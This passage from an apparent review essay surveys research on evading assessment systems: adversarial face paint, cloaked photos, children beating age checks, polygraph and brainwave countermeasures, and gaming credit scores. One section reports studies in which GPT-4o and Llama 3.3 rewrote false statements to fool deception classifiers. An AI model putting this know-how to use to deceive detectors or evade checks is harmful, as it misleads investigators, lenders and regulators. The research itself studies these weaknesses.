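| FaceNet (CASIA data) | 0.986 | 0.900 | 0.553 | 0.035 |
| SFace (synthetic data) | 0.989 | 0.902 | 0.680 | 0.041 |
| IDiff-Face (synthetic data) | 0.986 | 0.907 | 0.787 | 0.365 |
| IResNet50 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.801 | 0.310 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.907 | 0.497 |
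| SwinFace (transformer) | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 0.487 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.442 |
| IResNet100 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.117 |
| IResNet18 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.168 |
| **Mean** | **0.995** | **0.949** | **0.802** | **0.262** |

Paint alone accounts for about 5 points of the 19-point drop, so the computed pattern clearly did more. But most of the drop came from the two FaceNets and the two models trained on synthetic faces. All three transformers stayed above 0.9. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that larger conventional networks also held up well. IResNet100 did, but IResNet18, the smallest in its family, had the best result of all, so size doesn't explain the difference.

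The last column shows the results they had expected. Before painting anyone, they asked an image generator to add the patterns to 92 photos of 32 people, and the most effective pattern cut average accuracy to 0.262. On real skin, the same pattern caused about a quarter as many errors. The simulation greatly overestimated how well a painted face would hide someone, but it correctly identified which of the three patterns would work best on real faces.

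The conditions of the real test made it hard for the paint to work. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, each person's photos were all taken on the same day, and the researchers had set each recogniser's threshold using that day's unpainted photos. Paint lowered the similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it. Several participants, however, reported that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a very strict threshold because letting in a stranger is a serious mistake, so a smaller drop in the score can keep the phone locked.

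For a related reason, they think paint might work better against searches of enormous databases, such as India's Aadhaar identity system. Suppose paint cuts the similarity between a woman's face and her own file photo from 0.7 to 0.4. If the database holds 20 people, the closest stranger may score 0.2, so she is still the best match. If it holds a billion, some strangers will probably score above 0.4 and rank ahead of her. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Police also often want a list of candidates rather than one name, and she might still be on the list.

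Kaznacheev and colleagues got stronger results with their forehead patch. They filmed ten people walking towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace, the recogniser they had used to build the patch, misidentified 63% to 72% of the frames, and FaceNet, which they hadn't used, misidentified 92% to 99%. But FaceNet's type of model also did worst against paint, so its failure is weak evidence about newer systems. The share of misidentified frames also makes the patch look more effective than it is, because a recogniser that gets a third of the frames right still makes hundreds of correct matches in a minute of video.

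Disguises that work in simulation often work less well in front of a real camera. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods for hiding identity, reports that patterns lose much of their effect after real capture if their designers ignored what lenses, sensors and image compression do to a picture. Methods that account for these effects do better but tend to need a projector or a 3D-printed mask. The survey also notes that researchers rarely measure how conspicuous a disguise is. For a person in the street, this may be the largest part of the manipulation cost, since a face covered in chevrons attracts other people's attention.

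### Shirts, scarves and masks

Object-recognition cameras label people, vehicles and bags rather than looking for faces, and can raise an alarm when somebody lies on the ground or loiters. Police recently installed these cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin subway station, and the artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response.

Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes trying the shirt. A screen showed him inside a green box labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. Weckert had made the shirt's pattern by changing its colours and shapes step by step while a detector output a confidence score for the presence of a person.

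The detector he used belongs to YOLO, a family of open-source models that many such cameras run. Police haven't said what software the cameras at Kottbusser Tor run, so Weckert doesn't claim that the shirt works there. He also expects to need a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Koebler's demonstration shows that the shirt can defeat one known detector at close range, but he gives no failure rates for different distances or angles. The shirt also leaves the wearer's face uncovered for any camera that looks for faces.

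A plain covering doesn't depend on a particular model in the same way, because it removes the cue instead of distorting it. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* says the most effective gear may already be in readers' closets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also judge that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide people better than their own patterns, though they didn't photograph anyone in a scarf or mask. Some places restrict face coverings by law.

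The available test results suggest that how much of the face is covered matters a great deal. Kaznacheev and colleagues compared their computed patch with a plain grey rectangle on the forehead. In digital tests, the rectangle made ArcFace fail on only 2.3% of comparisons and FaceNet on 15.9%, while the patch made them fail on 80.7% and 86.4%. Ordinary glasses didn't help. In the paint experiment, recognisers were on average almost 2 points more accurate on people who kept their glasses on. For masks, Kaznacheev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a fabric mask printed with an adversarial pattern cut re-identification on security cameras to about 3%. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering half the face with cloth.

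### Cloaking photos before posting them

Makeup and clothing protect a person while a camera is pointing at her, whereas *photo cloaking* is meant to work later, by corrupting the reference photos used to identify her. Companies such as Clearview AI have copied billions of photos from the web to build their databases. Before posting her pictures, a user makes small changes to the pixels so that a recogniser relying on those pictures will fail to match her real face when a street camera captures it.

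*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) popularised altering photos to mislead face recognition. The tool picks a person who looks very different from the user and adjusts each of the user's photos until a recogniser gives it a list of numbers close to that person's, while limiting how much the photo visibly changes. In one illustration, it shifts the numbers for Gwyneth Paltrow's photos towards Patrick Dempsey's. A gallery built from the altered photos then links Paltrow's name to the wrong numbers, so the numbers for a new, unaltered photo of her are closer to somebody else's. Shan and colleagues reported protection above 95% in their experiments, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

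Cherepanova and colleagues argued that these tests were too easy, partly because the gallery for the commercial services had only 50 images. They built a rival tool, LowKey, and designed its cloaks to transfer better. It attacks four recognisers at once, so that a cloak doesn't depend on the quirks of one. While computing the cloak, it also runs the photo through detection, alignment and cropping, as a real system would, and requires the cloak to work on a blurred copy too. The researchers tested both tools with photos of 530 celebrities, and for Amazon added a million pictures of other people. The table gives the share of new photos that each service matched to the right person.

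| Photos in the gallery | Amazon, best match | Amazon, top 50 matches | Microsoft, best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes gave almost no protection against anyone willing to look through 50 candidate matches. LowKey protected photos almost perfectly against both services as they worked in early 2021.

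Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no cloak can be good enough, because the user has to commit first, as the school does in Hardt and colleagues' game when it sets a rule and families respond. Once a company has copied her photo, it can try every recogniser invented afterwards, and she can't change the cloak on that copy in response, as she could in an ordinary arms race.

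They showed that this had already happened. The first version of Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, worked only against the recogniser its designers had built it on. An updated version worked against several more, but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a month before the update. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month as LowKey. Nobody had designed MagFace or CLIP to resist cloaks. Switching to the new Fawkes didn't protect people who had already used the old one. When half of a user's photos had the old cloak and half had the new, a recogniser that the new cloak fooled completely when used alone made errors only 6% of the time.

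A company that doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking tool to train its own recogniser. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tool on public photos of celebrities and trained a recogniser to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar lists of numbers. The recogniser had failed on 55% to 77% of new photos of cloak users before this training, but afterwards it failed on them no more often than on photos of anyone else. They also trained a program that detected cloaked photos with 99.8% precision. A company could use it to discard cloaked photos, and police could use it to pick out people who were trying to hide.

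The cloaks therefore gave the company extra training data and did no lasting damage to its system. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a resistant recogniser alongside MagFace. The combination matched or beat MagFace's accuracy on ordinary photos and still recognised most cloak users. Most people also have uncloaked pictures online already, and adding one to a user's cloaked photos undid much of the protection. The outcome is worst for people who would have kept their photos offline but post them because they trust the cloak.

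Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that people who disguise themselves in front of a camera have the advantage over the recognition system, unlike people who post altered photos, because the system is already in place and they can adapt to it. This is true only if they can find out what the system is, which Weckert couldn't. And if the operator stores the footage, the disguise in it can't be changed, just as with a posted photo, and a better recogniser can search it years later.

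Researchers have continued to publish cloaking tools, often reporting very high success rates. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined 13 methods published since 2021. They found that the later ones whose evaluation they could check gave the recogniser a whole photo or a rough crop, although real systems align the face first. Alignment resamples the photo, which can blur away a cloak tuned to a different pixel grid. When they put the same protected photos through realistic alignment, the success rate of a standard cloaking attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. Against three modern recognisers that hadn't been used to develop the attack, it lost 90% to 98% of its measured protection.

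Despite their result, a careful designer can still build a cloak that works on current software. A different attack, which they had developed themselves, lost only 7% in the main test, though it lost 20% to 69% on the three modern recognisers. Taking alignment into account when computing the cloak, as LowKey did in 2021, raised protection by 24 to 58 points on those recognisers and a commercial system.

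*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests cloaks against a tracker who starts with one photo of the target, searches online for more, and adds each one the recogniser finds to the gallery. Cloaked photos of one person tend to resemble each other because the tool pushes them all towards the same other face, so identifying one helps the tracker identify the rest. Clip2Protect, a leading method, protected fewer than 20% of photos against this strategy. Fan and colleagues' tool, which varies the cloaks, raised protection by more than 40%.

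*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) computes one reusable cloak from a single photo of the user, so she doesn't have to process every picture separately. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains its cloak against software that tries to remove it. Neither approach lets a user update a photo that someone has already copied, so the cloak on that photo also has to work against recognisers developed years later.

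### Looking old enough

Age checks give people a reason to show their faces to a camera and change what the software infers. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Some platforms estimate age from a selfie or a short video. To pass, a 14-year-old only has to look a couple of years older and doesn't have to hide her identity.

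Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, held focus groups with 15 Australians aged 12 to 16 in the first months of the ban. The researchers note that press reports before the ban had named disguises, AI-generated images and VPNs (which hide a user's location) as likely ways around it. Participants described the checks as easy to get around. They had experimented to learn how the systems worked, and they shared what they knew about the weak points. Fifteen volunteers can show that some children get past the checks, but not how many try or how often they succeed.

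Nansen and colleagues also cite a survey of parents by eSafety, the Australian regulator, which suggested that about 70% of the children who had been using certain major platforms could still get into their accounts. This should not be credited to disguises, because the focus groups also described uneven enforcement, and children who aren't checked don't need a disguise.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested how often simple disguises get children past age checks. They used software to draw stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye makeup on photos of children under 13, then ran the photos through seven age-estimation models, counting an estimate of 13 or over as a pass. Among children whom a model had correctly estimated to be under 13 before the change, stubble got an average of 20.8% through,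 compared with 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for a moustache.

Results varied widely between models. Stubble got about 61% of these children past MiVOLO, the most vulnerable model, on two of the three photo collections, but no more than about 7% past LLaVA-1.6 on any of them. A drawn moustache made MiVOLO slightly more likely to judge a child correctly, although news reports have described a child beating an age check with a fake one. More realistic moustaches, added by an image generator, raised the average success rate from 2.5% to 15.7%. Every disguise, including stubble, helped girls slightly more than boys.

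The models misclassified about 12% of the children as 13 or over even when their faces were bare, and 29% when stubble was added. Sarridis and colleagues note that nobody in their study wore a real disguise, and that platforms can combine a face estimate with other evidence, such as account activity. Their figures therefore measure the weakness of the face models, not a child's chance of getting an account.

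This weakness looks fairly easy to reduce. Sarridis and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of the existing models, adding one altered picture for every hundred pictures of underage children. With ordinary training, adding stubble still changed the MiVOLO version's result from underage to adult for about 34% of the children it had classified correctly without stubble. With a training method designed to stop models from relying on misleading features, this fell to under 4%. But they used the same software to draw the stubble in the training and test pictures, so the fix may not work as well on a false beard.

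Retraining also can't help when the picture doesn't come from a camera. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) notes that a user on a computer can install software that poses as a webcam and supplies a synthetic face, and that playing a video in front of a real camera or wearing a 3D mask may also work. According to the paper, modern phone cameras block fake webcams with cryptographic checks, but ordinary webcams lack them.

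## Controlling the body and the story in lie detection

A street camera can capture a person's face without her cooperation, but most lie-detector tests require her to sit down and answer questions, so she knows she is being tested and can usually find out how the test works. Examiners and software try to infer whether she believes what she is saying, using her bodily reactions, brain activity or choice of words, and she has some control over all three.

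### The comparison-question polygraph

A polygraph records bodily processes such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, and a truthful person who fears being disbelieved may sweat as much as a liar. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence by an American expert committee, describes the main ways of making this comparison.

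In a comparison-question test, the examiner first goes over the procedure and the issues in an interview that can last two hours or longer. Some examiners also have the examinee pick a playing card and then deny having picked each card in turn, mainly to convince her that the machine can catch a lie. The examiner then asks two kinds of question. *Relevant questions* concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" *Comparison questions* concern general misconduct, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" Most people have, but the examiner sets up the question so that they will say no. In another version, he tells them to lie.

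In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions because his answers to them could ruin him, while an innocent person reacts more strongly to the comparison questions because she is lying or unsure about her answers. In formats with numerical scoring, the examiner rates the difference for each bodily measure on a seven-point scale, adds up the ratings and applies a threshold.

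The weakness is that the examinee can influence both sides of the comparison. Suppose reactions run from 0 to 10, and a thief scores 8 on the question about the theft and 5 on the comparison question, so the examiner judges him deceptive. If he can raise his second reaction to 10, he produces the pattern expected of an innocent person, even though the theft question still alarms him just as much. This is much easier than staying calm. The National Research Council notes a widespread belief that countermeasures can't reduce reactions to the relevant questions, but it found no research on this.

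### Laboratory tests of polygraph countermeasures

Most of the evidence that raising reactions to the comparison questions works comes from the psychologist Charles Honts and his colleagues. Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general community. Twenty were innocent and 100 were guilty of a mock crime. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty people to use either a physical countermeasure (slight pain or muscle tension) or a mental one (counting backwards). An examiner then tested everyone using techniques from real cases. About half of the trained people beat the test.

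Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, found that 60% of the guilty subjects in four mock-crime experiments had tried a countermeasure without training. Most often they tried to relax or control their breathing. In theory this is a poor choice, because the test compares responses to relevant and comparison questions, and relaxing throughout lowers both.

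The National Research Council took the experiments seriously but listed several reasons for caution. One research group had produced most of the evidence. All the crimes were staged, and most studies used researchers rather than professional examiners. The studies measured whether people passed, but most didn't check whether the countermeasure had changed the intended reactions. Later studies by the same group found that examiners were bad at spotting countermeasures, but those studies had the same limitations. Some polygraphs now have motion sensors to detect muscle tension.

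The stakes were also low. In his first experiment, Honts (1982) offered 48 psychology students credit towards their grades if they passed, whereas a spy who fails may go to prison. Fear might make it harder for a spy to pass by strengthening his reactions to the relevant questions, since he would have to raise his reactions to the other questions further to hide them. But a spy could also be better prepared, because a foreign intelligence service could train him for months, while Honts's volunteers had only a short training session. The review found no public research on people with that much motivation and preparation, the people security agencies most need to catch.

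Innocent people also have reasons to use countermeasures, since they may not want to risk their careers on an imperfect test. But the council cites evidence that some countermeasures make innocent people more likely to appear deceptive, and several agencies told it that they may treat suspected countermeasures the same way as a failed test.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The kind of damage countermeasures do depends on what share of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council imagines 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expects of real polygraphs. At that accuracy, a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. A threshold that catches 80% of the spies also fails about 16% of the innocent employees.

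That means 8 of the 10 spies fail, along with 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. A more lenient threshold would cut the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but 8 of the spies would then pass.

Now suppose half of the 8 spies who would have failed use countermeasures successfully. The table compares this case with that of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, who take a test with the same error rates.

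| People tested | Countermeasures | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Guilty among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | None | 8 | 1,598 | 2 of 8,394 |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Half of those caught get through | 4 | 1,598 | 6 of 8,398 |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | None | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 of 5,200 |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 guilty | Half of those caught get through | 2,000 | 800 | 3,000 of 7,200 |

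The agency now investigates about 400 loyal employees for every spy it catches, instead of 200. It has no easy way to notice the change, because the number of people who fail the test only drops from 1,606 to 1,602. The police would see failures fall from 4,800 to 2,800, which might make them suspicious. The main harm to the police is that a pass becomes less reliable. Without countermeasures, 19% of the suspects who pass are guilty, but this rises to 42% when suspects use them.

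The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, even before allowing for countermeasures. It accepted that testing might still deter spies or prompt confessions. Those benefits depend on people believing the polygraph works, so they may weaken as advice on beating it spreads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's screening programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

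### Testing for hidden knowledge

A *concealed information test* looks for recognition rather than lying. Suppose a burglar climbed in through a bathroom window and the police have kept this detail secret. The examiner asks a suspect whether he used the front door, the back door, the garage, the cellar or the bathroom window. He says no each time, but if he is the burglar, he should react most strongly to the window. An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the window by luck. With four such questions, she has only a 1 in 625 chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer every time.

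The test protects innocent people better than a comparison-question test does, as long as the details haven't leaked. But it works only when investigators have a specific incident and several facts that only they and the culprit know. It therefore can't screen employees for spying that may never have happened.

The concealed information test, also called the concealed knowledge test, shares the polygraph's weakness because the examiner still compares two sets of reactions. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), Honts and colleagues tested 40 people after a mock crime and offered money to anyone who passed. Muscle tension and counting backwards both made the test less accurate, and muscle tension had the larger effect. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, an overview of the method, reports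 that countermeasures work best when people strengthen their reactions to the neutral items. In two studies, mental countermeasures made sweating less informative but had no effect on a measure of breathing. Recording several cues may therefore preserve some information when people can distort only one.

Researchers hoped that brain activity would be harder to fake. The *P300* is a change in the brain's electrical activity after a person sees something. *A comment on Farwell (2012)* puts its peak at roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds. The P300 is larger for items that stand out as rare. If a burglar who broke in through a bathroom window sees a list of possible entrances, the bathroom window should produce a larger P300 because it is the only meaningful item on the list.

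In 2004, J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that people could beat this version as well. They taught guilty volunteers to make small, secret responses to some of the irrelevant items, so that those items became meaningful too. One version of the test then caught only 18% of guilty volunteers, down from 82%.

The countermeasure worked partly because of how the researchers had arranged the task. Each time an item appeared, the volunteer also had to decide whether it was a designated target, which required a different response. According to *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the proposed explanation is that the secretly meaningful items and the crime details competed for attention, which shrank the P300 to the crime details. Rosenfeld's group then designed the *Complex Trial Protocol*, which separates recognising an item from deciding whether it is a target. Without the competition,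 the crime detail produces a larger P300 and stands out more clearly.

*The effect of mental countermeasures*, a study of a newer brainwave test, cites three experiments in which the redesigned test resisted countermeasures. Rosenfeld was an author of at least two of them, so this evidence has the same drawback as Honts's, in that much of the support for the method comes from the people who invented it.

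His group has also examined whether the stakes matter. In *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, Rosenfeld, Davydova and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to fake memory loss and paid some of them to beat the test. In earlier studies, incentives had usually strengthened the sweating response to concealed items, but here they did not change the gap in P300 between familiar and irrelevant items. This suggests that laboratory results may carry over to higher stakes better for brainwaves than for sweating, although a small payment is a weak substitute for the threat of prison.

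Brain scanners have the same problem with irrelevant items. In *Lying in the Scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, to detect concealed information. Accuracy was 100% when nobody used countermeasures, but fell to 33% when participants made tiny hidden movements in response to some of the irrelevant items. The more expensive sensor didn't help because the method still depended on a comparison that participants could distort.

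### Resisting a language decoder

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) had the more ambitious goal of recovering the gist of what a person was hearing or imagining, without a list of items to compare. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner. The researchers used the recordings to fit a model for each person that predicted that person's brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new recording, the program had a language model propose next words and kept the word sequences whose predicted activity best matched the scan.

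The volunteers could make decoding significantly worse by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story while the recording played. A person could also resist by refusing to provide training data, since a decoder built from other people's scans did barely better than chance.

Later work has weakened the second defence. In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth adapted a decoder trained on other people's brain scans to a new person with about an hour of her own scans, some recorded while she watched silent films. She still has to keep her body still and pay attention, and she can still resist by telling herself another story. But the volunteers in the original study resisted only for short periods, in front of researchers they had agreed to help. Nobody has shown that a frightened person could resist throughout a long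 interrogation, or outlast an interrogator who waited for her to tire.

### Software that judges a written statement

Software can also judge honesty from a statement alone, with nothing attached to the speaker or writer. Researchers collect statements they believe are true or false, convert the words into numbers, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The method is based on the idea that people describe real memories differently from invented ones, for instance with more sensory detail or more checkable facts.

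Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 models that classify statements as truthful or deceptive, drawn from 25 years of research. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Older methods, in which trained people code a statement by hand, are about as accurate. Newer techniques have helped little. Language models trained specifically for the task were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models, but large general-purpose models, mostly used without such training, were slightly less accurate.

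General-purpose chatbots are much worse on their own. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave 700 statements to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got an average accuracy of 54.6%, about the same as people's. They also gave the models academic papers on seven theories of deception. The papers didn't improve accuracy, but the models labeled 32% of the statements true with one theory and 88% with another.

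Even 74% is too low for screening. If a program were equally accurate on lies and truths, it would catch 7 or 8 of the 10 spies in the earlier example and wrongly flag about 2,560 loyal employees. True accuracy may also be lower than 74%. Only 24% of the models in the full review had been tested on data from an independent source, where accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average. Some models trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another. A quarter of the research reports also used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a model could do well by learning where a review came from.

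Lies that matter are also difficult to study. In an experiment, researchers can know who is lying, but the liars have little to lose. Court transcripts contain lies with serious consequences, but researchers usually have to infer who lied from the verdict, which may be wrong. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12% of reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

### Rewriting a lie with a language model

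Changing the wording of a statement takes less skill than controlling a bodily reaction, and a language model can do it in seconds. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested this in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using 505 short accounts of personal events. About half described something that had happened to the writer in the past six months. The other writers read a brief summary of someone else's event and made up a story to fit it.

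In their first study, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to rewrite the false stories so that people would believe them. The accuracy of a language model trained to detect lies fell from 78% to 71%, while that of a simple program that counted words stayed at 64%. In the second study, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite stories to fool the word counter, and told it how the program worked, how the program had scored the story, and which ten word stems influenced the score most, such as "ago", "recent" and "day". The word counter's accuracy fell to 51%, which is no better than guessing. When GPT-4o rewrote stories to fool human readers instead, the word counter's accuracy was still 63%.

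Human readers who judged how detailed each story was could also tell true from false slightly better than chance, unless GPT-4o had tailored the false stories to them. Lies rewritten to fool one judge therefore worked poorly on others, so a liar who doesn't know what will judge her statement can't reliably tailor it.

She doesn't need that knowledge if she can try repeatedly and see her score. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave people and Llama 3.3 up to ten attempts to change a classifier's verdict on a statement without changing its meaning, and showed them the classifier's score after each attempt. The researchers used only statements that the classifier had judged correctly with high confidence.

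| Who rewrote the statement | Lies judged truthful | Truths judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, told only to paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama was much better than people at making lies look truthful, but it almost never made true statements look deceptive. Its rewriting made statements look more truthful whatever the researchers asked for. The plain paraphrase in the last row may matter most in practice, because it involves no intention to deceive the classifier. More than a third of the paraphrased lies got past the classifier, so translating or summarizing a lie might have the same effect.

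After Llama's rewriting, the classifier judged 96% of the truths and 91% of the lies to be truthful. A "truthful" verdict was therefore almost useless, but the underlying scores still contained information. In a random pair of one true and one false statement, the true one scored as more truthful 77% of the time, even though Llama had been trying to make the true ones look false. An operator who knew that everyone was using a language model could recover some accuracy by raising the threshold for a "truthful" verdict, much as the insurer subtracted the average amount of gaming from everyone's step count. But this would also reject some honest people who had written their statements themselves.

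Rewriting a statement also leaves traces. Pfründer and colleagues trained simple programs that told original statements from rewritten ones about 80% of the time. Detecting a rewrite does not show that the person is lying, because honest people also use language models to improve their writing.

Pfründer and colleagues paid the people in these experiments £9 an hour to rework a stranger's story, so none of them were defending their own lies. Someone facing a fraud charge would have a stronger reason to use a language model, but the police are unlikely to show her a score after each draft. She may also have to answer questions about her statement in an interview, where she can't revise her answers before giving them.

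## Raising a credit score with and without becoming a safer borrower

A credit score summarizes years of records that lenders keep on their customers. Cofone and Strandburg argued that people have little chance to falsify data that third parties supply. Borrowers can still raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, and in the best-known method every record the bank reports is true.

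### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Modellers usually count a borrower as a bad risk if she falls at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next year or so. Most large American lenders use the FICO score, which FICO (formerly the Fair Isaac Corporation) calculates from credit bureau files. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) lists the cues that enter the score, which don't include income: payment history, outstanding debt, length of credit history, the mix of credit types and recent applications for credit. Payment history accounts for 35% of the score and length of history for 15%.

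One of the debt cues is *utilisation*, the share of a borrower's card limits that she is using. If she owes $1,800 on a card with a $2,000 limit, her utilisation is 90%. She can lower it to 9% in three ways.

| What she does | Reported debt | Reported limit | Utilisation | What she owes a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,800 | $2,000 | 90% | $1,800 |
| Repays $1,620 | $180 | $2,000 | 9% | $180 |
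| Repays $1,620 just before the bank reports her balance, then borrows it again | $180 | $2,000 | 9% | $1,800 |
| Joins another person's unused card with an $18,000 limit | $1,800 | $20,000 | 9% | $1,800 |

A borrower who repays debt becomes safer because she has less debt to keep up with. She is gaming the score if she joins the credit card account of someone she has no real tie to.

Timing a payment is a mixed case. A woman who clears her card every month can look heavily indebted if the bank reports her balance the day before she pays, and paying early corrects that. If she then borrows the money again right away, she has gamed the score. But she had to find $1,620 for a few days, which a borrower in serious trouble often can't do, so the low balance is still somewhat informative. Timing payments should also work less well on newer scores, which draw on 24 months of data instead of a single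 snapshot, according to the actuarial firm Milliman.

A borrower can also get rid of a cue. American law requires credit bureaus to investigate entries that consumers dispute and to delete those they can't verify. This protects people from mistakes, but someone can also game the rule by disputing a late payment that really happened and hoping the lender doesn't answer in time. A deletion can raise the borrower's score. Homonoff and colleagues cite estimates that a score rises by 10 to 15 points when a bankruptcy drops off the file.

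Volunteering extra data is neither gaming nor improvement, because the data are true and the borrower hasn't changed. With the UltraFICO score, which came out in a new version in May 2026, a consumer lets the lender see how she manages her bank account. FICO (2026) reports that about 79% of people with a serious negative entry on their credit file, but a favourable cash-flow history, would score higher. That figure covers only people whose bank records already looked good, and they have the most reason to share them. If sharing becomes common, lenders may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign, much as the university learned to draw inferences from "decline to state".

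### Renting a stranger's credit history

The last row of the table depends on a rule that regulators wrote to help wives. An *authorised user* can spend on someone else's card without being liable for the debt. In the 1970s women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that since 1975 a federal regulation has required lenders to report spouses who are authorised users and to consider those accounts when the spouses apply for credit. Lenders reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses, so scoring models had to treat them alike. A new user's file immediately showed the account's full history, even if the account was 20 years old.

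In 2007 companies began to sell this as a service, known as *piggybacking*. The customer paid a fee, part of which went to a stranger with a good account who added her as an authorised user. The customer never received the card or its number.

Avery and colleagues, all at the Federal Reserve, simulated what a customer could gain. They added an account to each of 232,467 credit files from 2003. The account was opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and a perfect payment record. They scored the files with a model built to resemble commercial ones, on a scale where a score of 25 means a quarter of people score the same or lower.

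Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points. People using at least 75% of their card limits, like the borrower in the table, gained 7.2. The gain was 19.4 points for people with *thin files* (no more than two accounts of their own) and 22.4 for people whose oldest account was under two years old. Among borrowers in the high-risk "subprime" range, about half of those with thin files moved up at least one risk category, compared with only about 8% of those with two or more recent delinquencies. Piggybacking therefore helps people with little credit history much more than people with a bad one. These gains are close to the maximum, because few rentable accounts would be as good as the simulated one.

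The researchers also rebuilt their model without any authorised-user accounts, and it predicted very slightly worse. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic fell from 57.1 to 57.0. This statistic takes the cutoff that best separates good borrowers from bad ones and measures the difference between the shares of each group that fall below it. The drop suggests that the accounts carried a little real information rather than mostly noise, perhaps because many authorised users share a household budget with the cardholder.

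But that result is weak evidence about piggybacking, because the data run from 2003 to 2004 and the companies appeared in 2007. The test shows how useful the cue was before strangers began to rent it out. Avery and colleagues didn't try to count the companies' customers, who are "difficult if not impossible" to identify from credit records.

FICO at first planned to stop counting authorised-user accounts altogether. The University of Illinois' *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap* (2007) warned that this would seriously hurt wives, and cited a survey in which 61% of authorised users were women. Avery and colleagues' figures suggest that most wives would have lost very little. Married women had almost exactly as many accounts of their own as married men, and dropping the authorised-user accounts lowered users' scores by only 0.3 points on average, though users with thin credit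 files lost about 5 points.

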